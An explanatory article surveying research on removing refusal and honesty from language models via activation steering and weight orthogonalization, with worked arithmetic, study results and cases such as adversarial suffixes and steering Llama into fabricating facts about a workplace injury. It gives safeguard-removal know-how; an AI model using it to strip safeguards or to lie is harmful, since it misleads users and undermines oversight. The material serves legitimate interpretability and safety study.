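# Removing Honesty and Refusal by Activation Steering and Weight Orthogonalization

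## Directions inside a language model, and what it means to remove one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, refuse requests that could lead to harm, and answer honestly. Activation steering and weight orthogonalization can weaken or strengthen these trained behaviours without further training. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes as it runs, while weight orthogonalization permanently changes the model's weights, the parameters set during training. Both techniques rely on the observation that a behaviour can depend on one direction, or a handful, among the thousands along which a model's internal state varies.

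Refusal is the best-studied case, and researchers know much less about honesty. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 openly available chat models. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

### Activations and the residual stream

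Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a series of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. It does this in two steps, first an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network that works on each token separately. Each step computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum of these additions is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads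 from and writes to. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

This design makes a model easy to tamper with, because changing the stream at one point changes the input of every later layer. But a later layer can write removed content back into the stream, so Arditi and colleagues erase a direction at every layer and every token.

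### Concepts as directions

An activation is a vector, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is a unit vector r, an arrow of length 1. The component of an activation x along r, written rᵀx, is how far x lies along r. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to sliders, which a model sets higher or lower for each input.

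According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to such directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) express the idea as a formula in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If features of the input have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and directions r₁, r₂ and so on, then the activation is the sum s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … A feature may be a very complicated function of the text, since only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. They expect networks to use this format because most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear operations, so a later layer can read a feature stored this way with a single weighted sum.

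The same paper explains why removing a direction can have side effects. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks can learn to use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between the features. They call this superposition. If large models do this too, deleting one direction also removes a little of every concept whose direction overlaps with it.

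Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which a model stores every feature as a direction, from a weak one, in which it stores some features that way. The strong version is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not one of the features stored as a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a place in that model, a feature and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in when two representations count as the same.

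Whether researchers find a linear direction can depend on how they define the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the experimenters instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did represent the board linearly, but by whose disc it was rather than by color. A search for "the honesty direction" might miss a linear representation for the same reason, because nobody knows in advance whether a model's categories match what people mean by "honesty".

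Lee and colleagues also stress that a feature can be readable from the activations without the model using it to produce its output, which matters for any attempt at removal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found an example when they looked for a direction that separates pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones. Strengthening or suppressing the direction that classified scenarios most accurately had little or no effect on the model's text. A cruder method, subtracting one class average from the other, gave the best results across their tests.

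### Finding a direction, adding it, deleting it

That cruder method is the difference in means, and it remains a widely used estimator, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). The researcher runs the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that do not, averages the activations in each class, and subtracts:

d = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

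Features that the two classes share tend to cancel out in d, while any differences between them remain, including accidental ones. If the harmful prompts also happened to be longer, for example, d would partly measure prompt length. Dividing d by its magnitude gives the unit vector r.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the average activation is (5, 4) with the behaviour and (2, 0) without it. The difference is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0.8). For a single activation x = (5, 2), the component along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6.

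Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + a·r

With a = 2, the activation moves to (6.2, 3.6), and its component along r rises from 4.6 to 6.6. A negative a lowers that component.

Directional ablation subtracts exactly as much of r as the activation contains:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

Here that means subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), which leaves (2.24, −1.68). The component along r is now zero, and the component at right angles to r is unchanged. Other names for this operation include projection steering, vector rejection and concept erasure. Weight orthogonalization builds ablation into the model's weights, which is possible because ablation is a linear operation.

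Steering with a = −4.6 would have produced the same point. But the two operations give different results for an activation with less of the behaviour in it, such as (1, 0.5), whose component along r is 1.0.

| Operation | Component of (5, 2) along r | Component of (1, 0.5) along r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Steering, a = 2 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, a = −4.6 | 0 | −3.6 |
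| Reflection, x − 2r rᵀx | −4.6 | −1.0 |

Ablation sets every activation's component along the direction to the same value. Steering shifts each component by a fixed amount regardless of its starting value, so a shift large enough to cancel a strong component pushes a weak one far past zero. The last row shows what Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, call a concept switch, which subtracts the component twice, reversing its sign but keeping its size.

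Ablation removes the honesty signal from the activations that later layers receive, whereas strong negative steering adds a large negative component, which may be the very signal that accompanies lying. If a model lies under strong negative steering, this shows that steering can make it lie, but not that its honesty depended on the direction. Ablation tests that dependence more directly, by checking whether honesty disappears when the direction is removed.

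Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ablation along the difference in means removes every linear correlation with the concept, and that it changes the activations less than any other linear transformation plus a constant that does the same. The proof assumes that the activations have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions. Real activations do not meet those conditions, and a concept can leave non-linear traces that the theorem does not cover.

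Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that a component of zero does not necessarily mean the behaviour is absent. In the example above, the average activation without the behaviour, (2, 0), has a component of 1.2, so ablation sets the component too low. They instead remove the component and then add back this average amount, which gives (2.96, −0.72) rather than (2.24, −1.68). In most models the correction is a refinement, but in one non-transformer network, plain ablation reduced the output to gibberish, while the corrected version left it coherent. If a model behaves strangely after ablation, it may therefore have lost the behaviour, or its activations may be unlike any that occurred in training.

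Steering and weight orthogonalization both differ from fine-tuning, the usual way to change a finished model. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on new examples, measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjusts the weights in many small steps. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to picking a different starting point in it, and steering to deflecting the model's path through it. Steering also stops as soon as the operator switches it off. Weight orthogonalization doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because it does reshape the landscape, but with a single formula instead of training. It needs example prompts to locate the direction, but no examples of the answers the editor wants.

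### Refusal, honesty and accuracy

A locksmith is refusing when he won't open a front door for a stranger with no proof of address. A friend who believes the chemist closes at six and tells you so is being honest, even if it closes at five and his answer is inaccurate. If he knew it closed at five but said six to get out of driving you, he would be lying, even though his belief was accurate.

Applying this to a language model requires some notion of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model lies when, under pressure, it states something else to get the listener to accept it. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. According to the paper, many tests that developers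 had presented as measures of honesty actually measured accuracy.

Ren and colleagues tested 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, and found that accuracy rose steeply with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). These scores are out of date as a guide to current models, but they show that honesty is not a by-product of knowing more. An experimenter who claims to have "removed" a model's honesty therefore has to know how often it lied before the edit.

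Contrasting prompts are also easier to find for refusal than for honesty. A chat model declines requests that look harmful and goes along with the rest, so harmful and harmless requests supply the two classes needed to compute a difference in means. People expect honesty in every answer, and no ordinary class of prompts should make a well-trained model dishonest, so researchers have to create the contrast. Zou and colleagues, for instance, told the model to be honest in one set of prompts and dishonest in the other. A direction found that way might represent honesty, but it might also represent playing a part or obeying an instruction to lie, and researchers cannot distinguish these from the arithmetic alone.

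A lie is also harder to detect than a missing refusal. Anyone reading the output can see that the model didn't refuse, but identifying a lie takes separate evidence of what the model would have answered without the pressure.

### Who can make the edit

All these operations need access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes the usual levels of access. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds access to the weights and activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is in between, and may expose some activations but not the weights.

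An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot has black-box access, so they cannot steer the model or ablate anything in it. They can only try to get around a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, which is a different kind of attack. The company that runs the model can both steer it and ablate parts of it. So can anyone who downloads a model with published weights, and so could a thief who copied private weights. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models have mostly been hosted. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can quickly and cheaply strip safeguards from models with published weights, and that the spread of a harmful capability cannot be undone.

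Someone who holds a model's weights can find the refusal direction and delete it. It remains unclear whether the same person could remove the model's trained honesty as easily, and whether developers could protect that honesty by training the model to spread it over many directions.

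## Experiments that remove refusal from open models

The claim that refusal depends on one direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the models had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, and others by training on which of two answers people preferred.

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at many places in the network, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the candidate that worked best on a small set of trial prompts. Deleting it had to stop refusals while barely changing answers to harmless requests, and adding it had to cause refusals. The main tests used different prompts. They call the work an existence proof. Because they selected the direction for these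 effects, the study shows that such a direction exists in each model, but not that every reasonable estimate of "the refusal direction" would have the same effects.

The researchers first tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal. They removed it from every activation while each model answered 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the unedited models refused. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" fell from 95% to 1%. An answer can lack these phrases and still be harmless, so the researchers also had a second model classify the answers. The share it labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

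The two measures disagreed on some answers, including three that a count of refusal phrases alone would misclassify. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the edited Gemma 7B suggested baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. The edited Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Conversely, the edited Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help but then complied with the request.

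The second test was whether the direction was enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues added it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga was "potentially harmful".

Each test addresses a weakness of the other. Removing the direction might stop refusals only because it damages the model generally, but such damage would not explain why adding the same direction produces fluent refusals. The edited models mostly scored within statistical error of the originals on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% in mathematics. Scores fell consistently only on a truthfulness benchmark.

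Arditi and colleagues also compared deleting the direction with subtracting a fixed amount of it. Both reduced refusal phrases in Llama-3 8B to 1%. But subtraction more than doubled the model's prediction error on ordinary text the unedited model had written, from 0.195 to 0.441, while deletion raised it only to 0.213. Activations for harmless requests contain little of the refusal direction, so deletion changes them less than subtracting a fixed amount does, which fits this result.

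### Making the deletion permanent

Weight orthogonalization has exactly the same effect as ablating r from the activations at runtime, because the residual stream is the sum of what each part of the model writes to it. If no part writes anything along r, the stream that later layers read contains nothing along r.

The parts that write to the stream are the table that turns tokens into vectors and the output matrices of the attention steps and the small networks. Let W be one of these matrices and t its input, so that it adds Wt to the stream. The edit replaces W with

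W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The new write, W′t, is the old one minus its component along r.

Now suppose that the stream x has no component along r just before this write, so rᵀx = 0. Ablating after an ordinary write gives

(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = x + Wt − r rᵀWt = x + W′t

which is what the edited matrix produces by itself. The stream then has no component along r before the next write either, and the same argument applies again. It holds at the very start because the edit also cleans the vectors in the token table. (Some components also add a constant to their output, and the edit has to clean those constants too.)

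If r is again (0.6, 0.8) and two components write (3, 1) and (1, 2), the projections of these vectors onto r are 2.6 and 2.2. Removing them leaves (1.44, −1.08) and (−0.32, 0.24), which add up to (1.12, −0.84). Ablating the total, (4, 3), removes a projection of 4.8 and leaves the same vector.

So every result for ablation at all layers also applies to the edited weights. But the edited model needs no extra operation while it runs, and its owner can share it like any other model. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. They argued that this did not much change the risks of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusal by fine-tuning. In their comparison, Llama-3 8B produced no refusal phrases after fine-tuning.

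### An exception: Llama-2 with a system prompt

The results varied more when Arditi and colleagues tested the edited weights on a standard benchmark of 159 harmful requests. They ran the benchmark with and without each model's default system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
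|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

*Share of harmful requests with which each model complied, from Arditi and colleagues.*

Llama-2's default system prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The safety instructions may have restored refusal in Llama-2, but they had little effect on the edited Qwen models. When Arditi and colleagues gave those models Llama-2's prompt, compliance fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B one. When they tried 12 different system prompts, compliance varied much more for Llama-2 7B (mean 30.0%, standard deviation 23.3 points)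 than for Qwen 7B (mean 76.7%, standard deviation 5.9 points).

The edited Llama-2 models could not write anything along the direction, yet with a system prompt they still refused most requests, so they had another way to arrive at a refusal. The claim that a single direction mediates refusal therefore holds only for particular models and prompts. The remaining refusals do little to safeguard published weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the system prompt.

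Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, separated refusing because a request is harmful from refusing because an instruction says to, and asked how many directions are needed to control each kind. They counted a behaviour as needing t directions if control improved as they used more directions, up to t, and then levelled off. They required that adding the directions cause the behaviour and deleting them stop it, with the text remaining coherent in both cases.

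Wang and colleagues found that deleting one direction was enough to remove refusal of harmful requests in both of their models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. This held even when the prompt also told the model to decline harmful requests, so the Llama-2 result may be peculiar to that family. But when the prompt told the models to refuse everything, deleting the same direction did little. Wang and colleagues then estimated new directions from pairs of refusing and cooperative answers to harmless questions, and even five of these did not give reliable control. Deleting them left Llama's refusals in place, and changed Qwen's only when it also made the output less coherent.

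One plausible reason is that a model told to refuse everything relies on its general ability to follow instructions, so an edit that blocked these refusals would have to damage that ability. The negative result is also weaker than the positive one, because the experiments covered only three ways of estimating directions, and a better method might find a small set of directions that works.

### Several directions that each remove refusal

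Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that a better search method finds more refusal directions. They started from a random direction, rather than averaging activations, and improved it step by step. They scored it on whether deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, whether adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and whether deleting it left the model's other answers unchanged.

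They then extended the search from single directions to cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding positive or zero amounts of a few basis directions that are at right angles to each other. With two basis directions, it's the quarter of a plane between them. They excluded negative amounts because a negative amount of one basis direction would work against the others.

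Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and measured how well deleting each one removed refusal. The worst directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline appeared at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the gains stopped at four dimensions.

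Two orthogonal directions can still be parts of one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then deleted one of the two while tracking the other. The deletion does not directly remove anything along the second direction, but activations in later layers had a smaller component along it, evidently because the layers in between compute one from the other. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which deleting either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer.

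Several refusal directions met this standard, but each additional one removed refusal less effectively than the one before. Deleting them together worked better than deleting one. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more worked better than deleting the difference-in-means direction, whereas deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. These results are the best evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal.

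An optimizer could find directions that break refusal when deleted but play no part in the model's normal operation. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues used a computer search to find adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent nonsense that an attacker appends to a request, that lowered the activations along one of the new directions. These suffixes produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did. So the input can lower the activations along the direction, and refusal falls when it does.

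Arditi and colleagues had seen something similar in Qwen 1.8B with the original direction. Adding a suffix to harmful requests reduced the component along that direction almost to the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads (parallel units of the attention step) that wrote most strongly along the direction shifted from reading the harmful request to reading the suffix. The researchers studied only one suffix in one model.

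Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they trained all their directions on the same targets, which they produced by deleting or adding the difference in means. The search therefore rewarded directions for imitating the effect of the difference in means, and it may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included declining hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others involved no harm, such as declining questions that treat the model as a person, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that sound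 dangerous.

Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal had different directions. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, directions for two different kinds typically scored 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for the same kind, estimated from different samples of prompts, scored above 0.95, so the differences between kinds were not noise.

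Steering along them nevertheless had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the two rates rose together in a similar way for every direction. The directions differed mainly in how much the rates rose for a given increase in strength. At one strength, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person took twice that strength to reach similar rates, 100% and 66%.

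The replies differed in wording. When a model was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it with the direction for missing information made it reply that it did not understand the question. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it reply that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. The direction for professional advice made it add that it was not a lawyer.

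Deleting directions gave different results from steering with them. Joad and colleagues deleted each direction in turn and measured what share of the harmful requests a model normally refused were now answered. The share was at most 14.1% in Gemma and ranged from 0.9% to 73.5% in Qwen. But deleting a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 87.1% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma and 69.5% in Llama.

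These numbers are hard to reconcile with some other results. Joad and colleagues also report that deleting the direction for safety refusals made such refusals collapse, yet in the pooled test, where most requests were of that type, deletion changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. The two results come from different test sets, but that may not explain so large a gap. Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all refusals with a direction they estimated from harmful requests alone and chose from many candidates. Whether deletion works seems to depend heavily on how researchers estimate the direction, so a failed deletion is weak evidence about how many directions a model uses.

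To find out why different directions steer alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. For every kind of refusal in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused requests from answered ones. Nearly 900 features were on all 11 lists. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of these shared features, plus rarer ones that affect the style of a refusal or belong to one topic. But some of the overlap was inevitable because 10 of the 11 kinds used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

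### Why one deletion can be enough

Deleting one direction can remove refusal even if many directions represent it, because what is enough to remove refusal is a separate question from how the model represents it. A small example shows how both claims can be true.

A hypothetical model's activations have two entries. A harmless request produces (0, 0), and a harmful one produces (3, 3), with one signal in each entry. The model could refuse either when the sum of the entries is above 4 or when at least one entry is above 2.

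| Direction deleted | What remains of (3, 3) | Rule 1: sum above 4 | Rule 2: either above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | refuses | refuses |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | complies | refuses |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | complies | refuses |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, −0.36) | complies | complies |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (2.52, 3.36) | refuses | refuses |

Under the sum rule, refusal uses two directions, but deleting either is enough to remove refusal. Deleting any positive mixture of the two also works, but deleting a mixture with a negative part may not. The two directions and their positive mixtures form a two-dimensional cone like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Adding enough of any direction in the cone to a harmless request also raises the sum above 4, so every direction in the cone passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests.

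The either-or rule is an example of redundancy, in which each of several components can sustain a behaviour without the others. Under this rule, deleting one signal alone fails. Deleting the mixed direction still works on (3, 3) because it removes most of both signals, much as the mixed direction of Joad and colleagues succeeded where most single ones failed. But if a request produces (5, 0), deleting the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), and the model still refuses. To stop all refusals, an attacker would have to delete both directions.

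Even when many directions can each remove a behaviour, an attacker may therefore need to delete only one. A large cone gives the attacker more directions to choose from and offers no protection by itself. Redundant signals would protect a model if they varied separately and no single direction captured them all. The published results look like a mixture of the two rules. Single directions often remove most refusals, as under the sum rule, but the gains from deleting several independent directions in Gemma 2 2B suggest some redundancy, which training could perhaps increase.

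Many signals may also feed into a single refusal signal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B further to refuse disguised harmful requests and analysed how its activations changed. One dominant direction predicted whether the trained model would refuse. Smaller directions, at right angles to it, responded to features of the prompt. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and another to a role-play in which the model was to act as a version of ChatGPT.

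Pan and colleagues then traced how signals in a middle layer contributed to the dominant direction in later layers, using a prompt that wrapped a harmful request in a fictional study. The signal for the harmful subject contributed strongly (0.517 on their scale), while the signal for the fictional framing had a small negative contribution (−0.108). They traced only this one constructed prompt, but if the pattern is general, recognizing what to refuse can involve many directions while carrying out the refusal still depends on one. Deleting that one direction would then be enough to remove refusal.

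### Recognizing harm and refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets of requests could capture either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining cases where a model wrongly answered a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one.

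A chat prompt ends with a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's words. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last formatting token. At the last token of the request, the requests that the model handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that it answered was close to other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request was close to others that it answered. Refusal also became much less common when the researchers left out the formatting tokens.

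Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to their conference slides. Adding either direction to harmless requests made models refuse them, so that test could not distinguish the two directions.

A further test separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues gave the model a request, such as one for help with making a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so the correct answer to a harmless request was the word that resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

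A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that "No" is an answer to the question, while refusing means declining to answer it. If the refusal direction only makes words like "No" more likely, it may not represent refusal at all. The researchers largely agreed, saying that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work in a shallow way by triggering words with a refusing meaning. They left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining.

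If the refusal and harmfulness signals are separate, a model can stop refusing while it still represents a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Used as a detector, that signal correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. A company could run such a detector on a model it hosts, but someone with a private copy of the weights could leave it out. *HARC*, a later proposal, instead trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

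### What ablation experiments cannot show

Ablation shows what a model does without a direction, but not what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Deleting a direction might end refusals whether it carries the final decision, carries the recognition of harm, or merely makes "I'm sorry" likely. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities with a question about harm, for which recognizing harm and producing refusing words led to opposite answers.

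Even if deleting the direction stops the model from refusing, this does not show that the direction contains everything the model uses to decide whether to refuse. The direction may be one necessary step in a longer process. The change in behaviour might also partly reflect the unusual activations that ablation can produce. Arditi and colleagues' checks on harmless text make this unlikely to be the main explanation for their result, but they cannot exclude it for every harmful request.

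The experiments also cover a limited range of models. The largest had 72 billion parameters, all had published weights, and most of the later work on how many dimensions refusal occupies used models with fewer than 10 billion. Joad and colleagues suggest that much larger models could have more redundant circuitry. The ablation results so far show little sign of this, since the edited Qwen 72B complied with harmful requests about as often as the edited 7B version. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models contain larger refusal cones, but this means only that more directions could be used to remove refusal.

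## Experiments that steer models towards and away from honesty

Researchers were steering honesty before Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues gave a chat model the same true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and recorded its activations at each token. Since the statements were the same, any difference between the activations came from the instruction. They reduced these differences to one direction with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. An activation's component along this direction showed which instruction the model had received in over 90% of new examples.

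Adding the direction made the model answer honestly when a prompt told it to lie, and subtracting the direction made it lie where it had been honest. For example, the model normally named Everest as the highest mountain in the world, but after the subtraction it placed the highest mountain in the United States. Zou and colleagues gave examples like this one but did not measure how often subtracting the direction made the model lie.

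Zou and colleagues did measure the effect of steering towards honesty, using TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Adding the honesty direction raised the score of Llama-2 7B from 31.0% to 34.1%, and that of the 13B model from 35.9% to 42.4%. Another method, which used more computation because it recomputed the contrast between honest and dishonest prompts for every question, reached 47.9% and 54.0%. They concluded that the models had been repeating human falsehoods that they internally represented as false. But TruthfulQA measures accuracy, so the scores might also have risen because the models handled trick questions more carefully.

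Zou and colleagues also trained small additional weight matrices to reproduce the effect of the recomputed contrast, which made the change permanent and raised the scores to 42.3% and 47.5%. *Representation Tuning* (2024) also made an honesty edit permanent by training it into the weights. Both methods need training, so neither is a counterpart to weight orthogonalization, which does not.

### Steering a model into fabrication

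*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that steering can make an honest model dishonest. Luikham gave Llama-3.1 70B a role, a fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (state something false) or to omit relevant truths. Others gave no such instruction but offered an incentive to deceive. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting it would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Because the prompt states the answer, a false reply is unlikely to come from ignorance.

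Luikham computed the difference in mean activations between deceptive and honest cases, separately for fabrication and omission and for each of the two sets of prompts. The best results came from activations at the last token before the answer. Luikham added each direction at several layers while the model wrote, and had GPT-4.1 Mini score the answers for each kind of deception.

| Kind of deception and prompt | Unsteered | Six random directions | Direction from instructed deception | Direction from incentives |
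|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, incentive to deceive | 6.2 | 3.9–7.3 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Fabrication, told to be honest | 0.0 | 0.3–0.7 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Omission, incentive to deceive | 49.7 | 37.1–51.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Omission, told to be honest | 1.1 | 3.6–5.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

*Average deception scores out of 100, from Luikham. An appendix gives slightly higher unsteered scores for the prompts that ask for honesty: 0.4 for fabrication and 2.3 for omission.*

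Fabrication rose from 6.2 to 84.8 when the model had an incentive to deceive, and from 0.0 to 78.3 when it was prompted to be honest. Random directions of the same strength had almost no effect, so the increase depended on the specific direction and not just on disturbing the model in general.

The answers remained readable, with average coherence scores falling from 100 to 97 on the prompts with an incentive and from 95 to 89 on those asking for honesty. But the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of prediction error, rose from 4.81 to 9.12, compared with at most 5.32 for random directions. On the logarithmic scale that Arditi and colleagues used, this is an increase of about 0.64, whereas deleting the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B added only about 0.02. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models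 and texts, but the honesty intervention clearly did more unintended damage to the model.

Stronger steering did not reliably produce more lies. When Luikham increased the strength by half, the fabrication direction from instructed deception fell from 84.8 to 78.7 on the incentive prompts. The direction from incentives fell from 45.9 to 29.0 as coherence dropped to 68. Luikham's ratings agreed with the judge's on 73% of answers at this strength, compared with about 87% under milder steering.

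It is less clear what the successful direction represents. Luikham obtained it by comparing prompts that ask for fabrication with prompts that ask for honesty, so adding it may have acted much like an added instruction to fabricate. In that case, the experiment overrode the request for honesty without removing whatever made the model honest. The direction computed from incentives cannot contain such an instruction, and it produced much less fabrication when the prompt asked for honesty (22.4), though it still worked well for omission.

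The unsteered model also fabricated readily when prompted to, scoring 92.8, so steering gave whoever controls the prompt little that they could not get by asking. Removing refusal gives them more, because the unedited models in Arditi and colleagues' experiments refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests.

More than one direction can apparently induce deception. The fabrication directions from the two sets of prompts both increased fabrication, although they were nearly orthogonal at the last token before the answer (cosine similarity 0.05). Luikham reports this similarity for a later layer than the ones steered, so it may have been different where the directions were applied. Still, the result resembles Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several orthogonal directions can each control refusal.

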